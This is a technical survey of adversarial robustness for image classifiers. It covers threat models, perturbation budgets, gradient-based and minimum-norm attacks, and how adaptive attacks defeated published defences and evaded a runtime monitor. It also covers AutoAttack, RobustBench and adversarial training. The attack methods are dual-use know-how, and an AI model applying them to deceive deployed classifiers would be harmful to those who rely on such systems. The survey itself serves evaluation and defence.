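NIST describes an attacker's knowledge as *white-box* (the attacker knows everything, including the parameters and any defence), *black-box* (the attacker can submit inputs and see answers, but knows little or nothing else) or *grey-box* (anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters). Black-box attackers may see the scores for each class or only the final label, and either can be enough for an attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model, attack that, and try the resulting inputs on the real target.

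Estimates of how much secrecy helps vary widely. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything. But in Biggio and colleagues' experiments on PDF malware, attackers with a substitute model did nearly as well as those with full knowledge. Even at a 33% success rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have a more than 85% chance of succeeding at least once.

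Keeping the model secret only makes the nearest error harder to find, and that protection ends when the model leaks. A designer who wants the margin to hold after a leak should therefore assume a white-box attacker.

Limits on queries delay attacks in the same way. A cap of 100 queries a day per account stretches a 1,000-query attack to ten days, or to one day if the attacker opens ten accounts. Raff and colleagues suggest making sign-up costly and retraining the model regularly, say every quarter, so that attacks go out of date. A cap protects least against *universal* perturbations, which are single patterns that change the answer on most images. After one search, the attacker can use the pattern on images they have never submitted.

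### What share of inputs must be protected

No classifier gets every ordinary input right, so a requirement to protect all of them would rule out every design. The designer has to set the share that must be protected, such as "at least 60% of test images are classified correctly and have at least the required certified radius". How much protection this gives depends on who picks the input. If attackers must use a particular image, such as one of their own face, there is roughly a 60% chance that no change within the budget can help them. If they can choose from thousands of images, they will pick one from the unprotected 40%.

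An average can also hide a class with no protection. With ten classes of equal size, a classifier meets a 90% requirement if it protects every image in nine classes and none in the tenth. Gaps between real classes are less extreme but can still be wide. In *DEM*, Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) tested a monitor that accepts a classifier's answer only if the answer stays stable under small random changes to the input. On one network, the monitor accepted 99% of correctly classified frogs but only 51% of correctly classified cats. Where some classes matter more than others, as stop signs do, each needs its own minimum.

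### An example: a required radius of 72/255

Later sections use the following case. A classifier receives 32×32 colour images, with each colour value between 0 and 1. The designer foresees chosen perturbations of $\ell_2$ length up to 36/255 and applies a safety factor of 2, so the required radius is

$$2 \times \frac{36}{255} = \frac{72}{255} \approx 0.282.$$

Papers on Lipschitz-bounded networks commonly report accuracy at both 36/255 and 72/255, which makes it possible to check the case against published results.

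Many other papers state their budgets in the max norm, so comparing results requires a conversion. For an input with $d$ numbers,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

The left side holds because the sum of squares includes the square of the largest change. The right side holds because none of the $d$ squares exceeds that one, with equality when every number changes by the same amount. Here $d = 3{,}072$ and $\sqrt{d} \approx 55.4$, so the required radius covers all perturbations of max-norm size $\varepsilon$ only if $55.4\,\varepsilon \le 72/255$, which gives $\varepsilon \le 1.3/255$. The common benchmark budget for such images is 8/255, which allows perturbations with an $\ell_2$ length of up to $55.4 \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, about six times the required radius.

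| Change to the image | $\ell_2$ length | Within the required radius? |
|---|---|---|
| Every colour value by 1 step of 255 | 0.22 | yes |
| One colour value by 72 steps | 0.28 | just |
| Every colour value by 2 steps | 0.43 | no |
| Camera noise with standard deviation 0.02 | about 1.1 | no |
| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 | no |
| Every colour value by 8 steps | 1.74 | no |
| A 4×4 square from black to white | 6.93 | no |

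The required radius thus suits an attacker who edits the file and wants to leave no visible trace. It does not cover a sticker, or even a 1% increase in the brightness of the whole picture. Camera noise also exceeds it, so the designer has to test tolerance of noise separately, although random noise of that length seldom changes the answer.

### When a margin is too large

Too large a margin makes a classifier give wrong answers, because a big enough perturbation turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines $\varepsilon^*(x)$ as the size of the smallest perturbation that would make people label the image $x$ differently. If the required radius exceeds $\varepsilon^*(x)$, some image within that radius shows something else, and a classifier that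 keeps its original answer for that image is wrong. The paper calls such an image an *invariance-based adversarial example*. The idea comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), which did not limit the size of the change.

Tramèr and colleagues made such images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the nearest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then made the test digit more like that image, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the same limit. Forty people then labelled samples of these images. At least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

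A classifier that came with a proof of at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel agreed with people on about 60% of the program's images and only 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was mathematically correct, and the classifier's answers did stay the same. The mistake was assuming that the right answers would too. If the limit were 0.5 per pixel, an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square. A designer who expected changes of 0.2 and routinely doubled them would set the limit at 0.4, and so would require the classifier to give wrong answers on some images.

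Ordinary test scores don't reveal this problem. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so the test set contains few or no images halfway between two digits. A classifier can score well using crude features that large perturbations leave intact. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, though presumably not in handwriting generally. Tramèr and colleagues also found that networks trained to withstand larger perturbations agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

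For small colour photographs the limit seems to be well above the required radius of 72/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that max-norm changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead human labellers on CIFAR-10. If every colour value changed by that much, the change would have an $\ell_2$ length of 5.4, 19 times the required radius. Some published defences have aimed to withstand max-norm changes of 32/255, which is probably too much.

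No single perturbation budget is right for every change. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and separately added imperceptible random noise of the same $\ell_2$ length to the original. A classifier should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but an $\ell_2$ budget either allows both changes or excludes both. The researchers also prove that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as the classification task itself, because with such a measure one could label any image correctly from its nearest labelled neighbour.

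### A margin for one kind of perturbation against another kind

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples with a max-norm budget of 4/255. Its robust accuracy against attacks of that kind was 71.0%. This fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between a max-norm perturbation and one with a limited $\ell_1$ size, and to 8.7% when the alternative was a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to 3 pixels. The $\ell_1$ size is the sum of the absolute changes, and it suits attacks that alter a few values a lot.

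Training against one type of attack protects against others to varying degrees. A network trained only on $\ell_1$ attacks kept 53.1% accuracy against an attacker who could choose between $\ell_1$ and max norm, while one trained only on rotations and shifts had no robustness to max-norm attacks. Training on whichever attack was worse for each image raised accuracy to 61.1% for the two norms and 65.7% for max norm with rotation. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker combine a partial rotation with a partial max-norm change, the 65.7% dropped to 56.0%. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), a follow-up that compared its own networks with theirs, cautions that Tramèr and Boneh's accuracies might be lower if the attacks restarted from several random points. However, Tramèr and Boneh report using 20 restarts on CIFAR-10.

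They also prove that such a trade-off is unavoidable in a simplified model of data. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that usually matches the class, and $d$ weak features that each lean towards the class by only a small amount $\eta$, proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who can change every number by $2\eta$ can reverse the lean of all the weak features while barely moving the strong one. An attacker whose changes can total at most 2 can flip the strong feature but has little effect on the sum of the weak ones. Whichever features a classifier relies on, one of these attacks defeats it, and its average error over the two is at least one half, no better than giving the same answer every time. Real images have more structure than the model, so the theorem does not show that the losses on CIFAR-10 were unavoidable.

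In practice, the designer in the example needs a separate requirement for a tilted camera.

### Whether attacks are likely enough to matter

Raff and colleagues argue that most businesses should not pay for robust models, because attacks are rare and cheaper protections exist. Their argument rests on a break-even calculation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on anything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

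$$(1-p)(1-A) + p \;=\; 1 - A + z, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z = pA.$$

If accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy by more than that, and Raff and colleagues estimate that it also takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If an error under attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary one, the same calculation gives

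$$z = \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}.$$

For $k = 100$ and the same 1% of attacks, the robust model could lose 48 percentage points and still break even. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan out of legal reach. So the calculation supports their position only where mistakes do little harm. It also overstates the benefit of robust models, which in reality still fail against many attacks.

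Raff and colleagues then review eight cases that others had presented as practical or real-world attacks, and find an easier remedy for most of them. Fraudsters took $77 million from a Chinese government tax office by using stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check, which in-person registration and a cryptographic key would have made much harder. A printed pattern on a hat can hide the wearer from face recognition, but it draws the attention of anyone watching. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could remove it. They see a need for robust models where a breach has exposed the system's data or where customers receive the model itself, as with antivirus software that anyone can take apart. They also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build on.

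Evasion in a broader sense is common. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. They also describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers identified 100 of these as adversarial, and the attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. None of these methods needs to stay within a small $\ell_2$ distance, which counts against treating a small $\ell_2$ budget as a description of what attackers do. The prominent real-world cases that Vassilev and colleagues discuss come from face recognition, phishing and malware detection, and none involves traffic signs.

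### The reply from aviation

In a safety-critical field, the harm from one failure can outweigh any benefit of ignoring rare attacks. Katz and colleagues note that aviation authorities accept a probability of at most $10^{-9}$ per operating hour for the failures they class as extremely improbable. The European aviation regulator's AI roadmap lists robustness to adversarial conditions among its basic requirements for trustworthy AI.

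Since nobody has shown that a whole neural network meets such a standard, Katz and colleagues propose judging each answer separately. Their monitor, DEM, makes 1,000 randomly changed copies of an input and counts how many receive the same label as the original. If the count is below a threshold set for that class, DEM flags the answer for a human expert. The method relies on adversarial inputs often lying in small mislabeled regions, so that random changes tend to restore the correct label. Katz and colleagues tested DEM on two CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial inputs of max-norm size up to 0.005, almost exactly the 1.3/255 covered by the required radius in the example. DEM caught 86% to 99% of the adversarial inputs, depending on the class and network, but it also flagged 1% to 50% of the genuine ones.

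Katz and colleagues concede that these results as a whole fall short of aerospace standards. They consider the best classes good enough, but the data cannot support that claim. Catching 99% of about 450 altered frogs leaves several undetected, and a sample of that size could not demonstrate a failure rate anywhere near $10^{-9}$. The attack also wasn't designed to evade the monitor, whereas a white-box attacker would look for a pocket large enough to pass the count. And the $10^{-9}$ target applies to normal operating conditions, so it limits the rate of chance failures, not deliberately caused ones. Aviation's software guidelines reserve level A for software whose failure could kill people. According to Katz and colleagues, published work had discussed certifying neural networks to levels C and D, but none had reached level A.

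## Measuring the margin by attack

Once a threat model is defined, a tester can measure the margin by attacking the system. The result is only as reliable as the search for successful attacks, and many published robustness figures turned out to be based on poor searches.

### The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

Most attacks follow the gradient of a loss $L(x, y)$, which the attacker chooses so that it grows as the classifier gets worse at giving the input $x$ its correct label $y$. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each number in $x$ changes, and the software that trains a network can compute it for any input. The attacker uses the gradient to change $x$ in a way that raises the loss.

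The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in their 2014 paper, does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

FGSM moves every input number by the full budget $\varepsilon$, up or down depending on the sign of the loss's slope with respect to that number. No max-norm attack with the same budget can do better against a linear classifier. FGSM can miss stronger attacks on a nonlinear classifier, because the slopes may change within a distance of $\varepsilon$ from $x$.

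*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient before each one:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ clips each input value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than $\varepsilon$ to that length. Testers often repeat the search from several random starting points because a single run can get stuck.

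Both attacks are easy to follow by hand on a model with two inputs and two classes. Let the first class's score minus the second's be

$$m(x_1, x_2) = 0.6 - x_1 + 8\,(x_2 - 0.25)^2,$$

so the answer is the first class as long as $m$ is positive. The slopes of $m$ are $-1$ for $x_1$ and $16(x_2 - 0.25)$ for $x_2$. The attacker starts at (0.5, 0.2) with a max-norm budget of 0.2, and wants to lower $m$, so each input moves against its slope.

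| Step | Slopes before the step | Point after the step | $m$ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.12 |
| FGSM, one step of 0.2 | (−1, −0.8) | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.08 |
| PGD, first step of 0.1 | (−1, −0.8) | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.02 |
| PGD, second step of 0.1 | (−1, +0.8) | (0.7, 0.2) | −0.08 |

FGSM overshoots in $x_2$ and fails. After PGD's first small step, the slope for $x_2$ has changed sign, so the second step reverses direction in $x_2$ and crosses the boundary. A third step would lead to (0.8, 0.3), and the projection would return $x_1$ to 0.7. A tester who ran only FGSM would record this input as robust at 0.2, although its robust radius in the max norm is 0.1.

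### Attacks that look for the nearest error

Testing whether a classifier withstands attack at a single perturbation budget doesn't measure how large its margin is. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) compares a classifier that resists attack on every image until just short of the budget with one that has no robustness at all, and both get a robust accuracy of 0%. Minimum-norm attacks avoid this problem by searching for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, and the size of that perturbation is an estimate of the robust radius.

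DeepFool treats the boundary as if it were flat. For a flat boundary, the shortest way across is

$$\delta = -\frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|^2}\,\nabla m(x),$$

with length $m(x)/\|\nabla m(x)\|$, the same expression as for a linear classifier. With more than two classes, DeepFool works this out for each rival class and heads for the nearest boundary. Real boundaries bend, so it recomputes the slopes at the new point and repeats until the answer changes. In the example above, one step leads to about (0.573, 0.259), where $m$ is 0.027, and a second to (0.600, 0.255), where $m$ is 0.0001. A tiny further push would cross the boundary. The total $\ell_2$ distance is 0.114, while the nearest point on the boundary is 0.107 away, so the estimate is about 6% too high.

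Carlini and Wagner's attack puts both aims into one formula and minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\big(m(x+\delta),\, 0\big).$$

The first term penalises long perturbations, and the second penalises those that leave the answer unchanged. If $c$ is too small, the objective is lowest at a perturbation too small to change the answer. The attack therefore tries a range of values for $c$ and keeps the shortest perturbation that changes the answer. In the example, any $c$ below about 0.21 leaves the answer unchanged, and any larger value leads to the boundary point at distance 0.107.

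Even a good search gives only an upper limit on the robust radius, and the software can loosen that limit further. Siedel and colleagues found that in one popular toolbox, the DeepFool implementation did not give tight distances, and all the PGD variants kept using their full budget after the label had changed. They got shorter perturbations by repeating a single small PGD step until the label changed, running another attack as well, and keeping the smaller result.

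### Gradient masking and the 2018 re-tests

A defence causes *gradient masking* when adversarial inputs still exist but the model's gradients no longer lead an attacker to them. The attack fails, so the measured robust accuracy rises even though the robust radius has not changed. Biggio and colleagues encountered an early case in 2013, when their search stalled on neural networks.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, all from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of the nine defenses relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially, while staying within each paper's own threat model.

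Each attack was *adaptive*, meaning its designers knew the defence and built the attack around it. Thermometer encoding, for example, is a defence that replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 changes nothing, and raising it past 0.7 flips a digit. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards with the real encoding but replaced it with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow over many steps. The same method works for defences that clean up an image before classifying it. Since the cleaned image is close to the original, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing.

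Other defences add randomness, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. The attacker responds by averaging the gradient over several runs. Ten runs were enough to defeat a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Another defence randomly resizes and pads the image. The paper that introduced it said an attack covering many of the random choices would be "computationally impossible", but averaging the gradient reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero.

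| Defence | Accuracy under attack in the original paper | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning the image before classification (best variants) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |

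The two papers whose defenses did not mask gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks did not lower their reported figures. A network with plain adversarial training kept 47% accuracy, while one that also used thermometer encoding kept 30% at the same attack budget. The encoding made the network less robust because it weakened the attack used in training.

### Signs of a weak test

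Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester distrust a robustness figure:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although a white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can.
- Some accuracy survives however large the budget grows. At a max-norm budget of 0.5, which allows the uniform grey square, the true robust accuracy with ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%.
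- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

The thermometer paper contained such a sign. Adversarial images made for a different network cut the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

The five signs can reveal that a defence masks gradients, but their absence does not prove that it doesn't. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat it as proof. They argue that the signs do not cover every case, and their main concern is defences that inject random noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might miss some cases.

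Adaptive attacks do not guarantee a reliable evaluation either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more published defences whose designers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. They picked the thirteen as teaching examples, so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general. But it shows that designers can sincerely try to break their own defence and still stop too early.

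### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take a lot of time, and nobody can standardise them because each one is made for a single defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set out to build a minimum test that anyone can run without tuning. They began by fixing two faults in PGD.

One fault of projected gradient descent (PGD) is its fixed step size. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point so far. The search therefore covers the whole permitted region first and then concentrates on the most promising part.

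The other fault is in the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes, the gradient of this loss is the gradient of the score margin multiplied by $-(1-p_y)$. At a score margin of 2, the factor $1-p_y$ is 0.12. If someone multiplies all the scores by 100, the margin becomes 200 and the factor about $10^{-87}$, which a computer working in single precision stores as zero. No answer has changed and the boundary is where it was, but the attack has lost its direction. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a ratio,

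$$-\frac{F_y - \max_{i \neq y} F_i}{F_{(1)} - F_{(3)}},$$

where $F_{(1)}$ and $F_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Any multiplier cancels out.

AutoAttack then runs four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD: one uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the ratio loss and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

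AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 published networks. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original test had used PGD with 180 restarts. Some of the CIFAR-10 results show why a single attack is not enough. All figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly under attack, at a max-norm budget of about 8/255.

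| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2018) | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 | 68.7 |
| Controlling neural level sets | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| k-winners-take-all | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

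The network in the third row is the one with vanishing gradients. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy barely lowered its accuracy from the clean 81.3%, but dividing the network's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD work again. In the last row, the black-box attack lowered accuracy more than any of the three white-box attacks, which is a sign of masking. FAB left accuracy there at the clean 79.3%. The combined figure of 18.5% was still too high. Repeating Square Attack from 30 starting points and running Auto-PGD once more lowered it to 7.4%.

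### The RobustBench leaders

That lower figure comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to every entry. It restricts the kinds of model it admits to keep out defences that merely disable gradient attacks. Designers could still tune a defence to AutoAttack, so RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks from outside and lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a max-norm budget of 8/255. About one in five of the images it classified correctly had a known adversarial version within the budget. The 2018 adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and an ordinary network had 0%. No entry on the list was newer than 2024. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the leading network had a clean accuracy of 75.22%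 and a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

Outside attacks have changed which method ranks first on the leaderboard. MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. Auto-PGD with Athalye and colleagues' substitute gradients lowered its score to 73.10%, which puts it second. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers transferred adversarial images from the network it was based on. A difference of one or two points on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one method is more robust than another.

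The example's required radius of 72/255 in $\ell_2$ also allows large changes to a single colour value, so these max-norm figures are not enough and the designer needs $\ell_2$ attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on five CIFAR-10 networks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, about 1.8 times the required radius, and 66% to 73% of the test images survived. The true share cannot be lower at a smaller budget. Judging by attacks alone, protecting 60% of images at the required radius is realistic, but the requirement is for certified radii, which attacks cannot provide.

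### Reporting a radius instead of a share

Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, turn robust accuracy around. Instead of fixing the budget, the designer chooses the share $\sigma$ of correctly classified inputs that may fail, and the *robustness margin* is the radius $\varepsilon_\sigma$ for which

$$P\big(r(x) < \varepsilon_\sigma\big) = \sigma.$$

With $\sigma = 5\%$, 95% of correctly classified inputs have a robust radius of at least $\varepsilon_\sigma$. This measure suits a designer who knows the acceptable failure rate but has no good reason to choose a particular budget. The designer can compare $\varepsilon_\sigma$ directly with the required radius.

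The calculation also gives a confidence interval for the robustness margin. The tester finds the robust radius of each image in a sample and sorts the values. With 200 images and $\sigma = 5\%$, a 95% confidence interval runs from the 5th smallest radius to the 17th smallest. On three networks for handwritten digits, Kielhöfer and colleagues needed about 200 images to tell reliably which of two networks had the larger margin, or about 100 if they assumed that the logarithms of the radii follow a normal distribution. They computed the radii with formal verification, which does not depend on the skill of an attacker. The formula also works with distances found by an attack, but the result is then an upper limit on the margin. With either method, the margin does not measure how small the radii are among the worst 5% of inputs, which an attacker who can choose the image will target.

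### When the score margin is a usable shortcut

Attacking or verifying every input a deployed network receives would take too long, so Ngnawé and colleagues worked out when the score margin can stand in for the robust radius. They call a network *margin-consistent* if the two quantities rank all inputs in the same order. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget, some cut-off on the score margin separates the vulnerable inputs from the robust ones without error.

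Real networks meet the condition only approximately. For the 17 CIFAR-10 networks with a strong rank correlation (0.68 or more), a cut-off that caught 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 also flagged 13% to 33% of the robust ones. For the other two networks, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.43, such a cut-off flagged over 80% of the robust images, which makes it nearly useless.

Even a model with high robust accuracy can fail this way, as one of the two exceptions had a robust accuracy of 63.89%, among the best in the group. Both exceptions came from training methods that directly push the boundary away from individual images. This may have disrupted the ordering, though two cases are too few to tell. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the ordering holds when the network's internal representation preserves distances near the boundary, up to a constant factor. For the two exceptions, they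 trained a small extra network on 5,000 images with known attack distances to predict the ordering from that representation, and the correlations rose to 0.57 and 0.62.

An attacker could also break the ordering. The adversarial images in the study had small score margins, so the cut-off would have flagged them too. But the attack that made them searched for the nearest boundary point, where the score margin is close to zero by definition. An adaptive attacker would push past the boundary until the score margin exceeded the cut-off, and Ngnawé and colleagues left such inputs to future work.

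### Planting weak points in the training data

Canary auditing creates weak inputs and then attacks them. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, took the idea from privacy research, where testers plant unusual records in the training data to see what a model leaks. They pick 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all of which a reference network places close to a decision boundary, and relabel each as its most likely wrong class. They train the defended network on the altered data, check which of the wrong labels it has learned, and run PGD on those images to recover the correct label.

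They tried this on standard adversarial training and two variants of it, MART and TRADES, with a max-norm budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks on ordinary images | Canaries learned | Learned canaries that the attack reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

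With standard adversarial training, half the usual budget was enough to reverse 61% of the learned canaries. The three methods have almost the same robust accuracy but quite different results on this measure. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard tests miss systematic weaknesses.

However, the two success rates are not directly comparable, because an attack on an ordinary image turns a correct answer into a wrong one, while an attack on a canary turns a wrong answer back into the correct one. A network that has memorised a single false label, surrounded by correctly labelled images of the same kind, should be easy to push back to the correct answer, and this could be counted in its favour. The choice of images near a boundary explains only part of the gap. When Jung and Szyller chose images at random for TRADES, the attack still reversed 52% to 54% of the learned canaries, compared with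 a success rate of about 39% on ordinary images. The audit also requires training the network on deliberately mislabelled data, so it tests a training method rather than the particular network a company is about to release.

The case for canaries is stronger for certified defences, because a single counterexample inside a certified radius would expose an error. Jung and Szyller found no such counterexamples in the two defences they tested. The certified radii were much smaller on canaries than on other images, though. For a network that averages its answers over random noise, the mean radius was 0.061 on canaries and 0.449 on ordinary images. For the other defence, the radius was zero on about 4.6% of the canaries.

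## Widening the margin by adversarial training

Developers can also use the attacks that measure a margin to widen it. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to label the altered inputs correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with their one-step attack, FGSM. The leading networks on RobustBench now use a later version built on PGD.

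### The min–max objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L_w(x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $w$ stands for all the network's weights and $L_w$ for its loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the perturbation within the budget that hurts this network most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem: choose weights for which even that perturbation does little harm. One step of training goes as follows.

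1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget and run PGD from there against the current weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255 within a max-norm budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, with the original labels.
4. Work out how that loss depends on the weights, treating the altered images as fixed, and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

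The trainer then discards the altered images, because the updated network has different weak points. The trainer treats the images as fixed when updating the weights, even though changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

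A linear classifier with two features illustrates the effect of such a step. Let the score be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with weights (1, 2), where a positive score means the first class. A training input (1, 0.1) from that class scores 1.2. With a max-norm budget of 0.2, the worst perturbation moves it to (0.8, −0.1), which lowers the score to 0.6 and makes the second feature negative. One step of gradient descent on the perturbed input, using the loss $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$ and a step size of 1, changes the weights to about (1.28, 1.96). The same step on the original input would have given (1.23, 2.02). The adversarial step reduces the second weight because the attacker can reverse the sign of the second feature, whereas the ordinary step increases both weights. The robust radius of the input rises from 0.40 to 0.46 after the adversarial step, compared with 0.44 after the ordinary one.

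The network also has to be large enough for its decision boundary to go around a small box centred on each training image, not just the image itself. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks for handwritten digits against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training made them accurate. Their large CIFAR-10 network was 87.3% accurate on clean images, down from 95.2% with ordinary training, and 45.8% accurate against 20 steps of PGD.

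### Why the training gives no guarantee

PGD finds some perturbation $\delta'$, not necessarily the worst one, so

$$L_w(x+\delta',y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L_w(x+\delta,y).$$

Brau and colleagues point out that the trainer therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst loss. This bound can fall while the true worst loss stays high, whereas reducing an upper bound would tighten the limit on the worst loss.

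Mądry and colleagues argued that the gap is small in practice. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Their test results still show a gap. The CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy against the 7 steps used in its training but 45.8% against 20 steps. The digit network kept 93.2% against 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting points.

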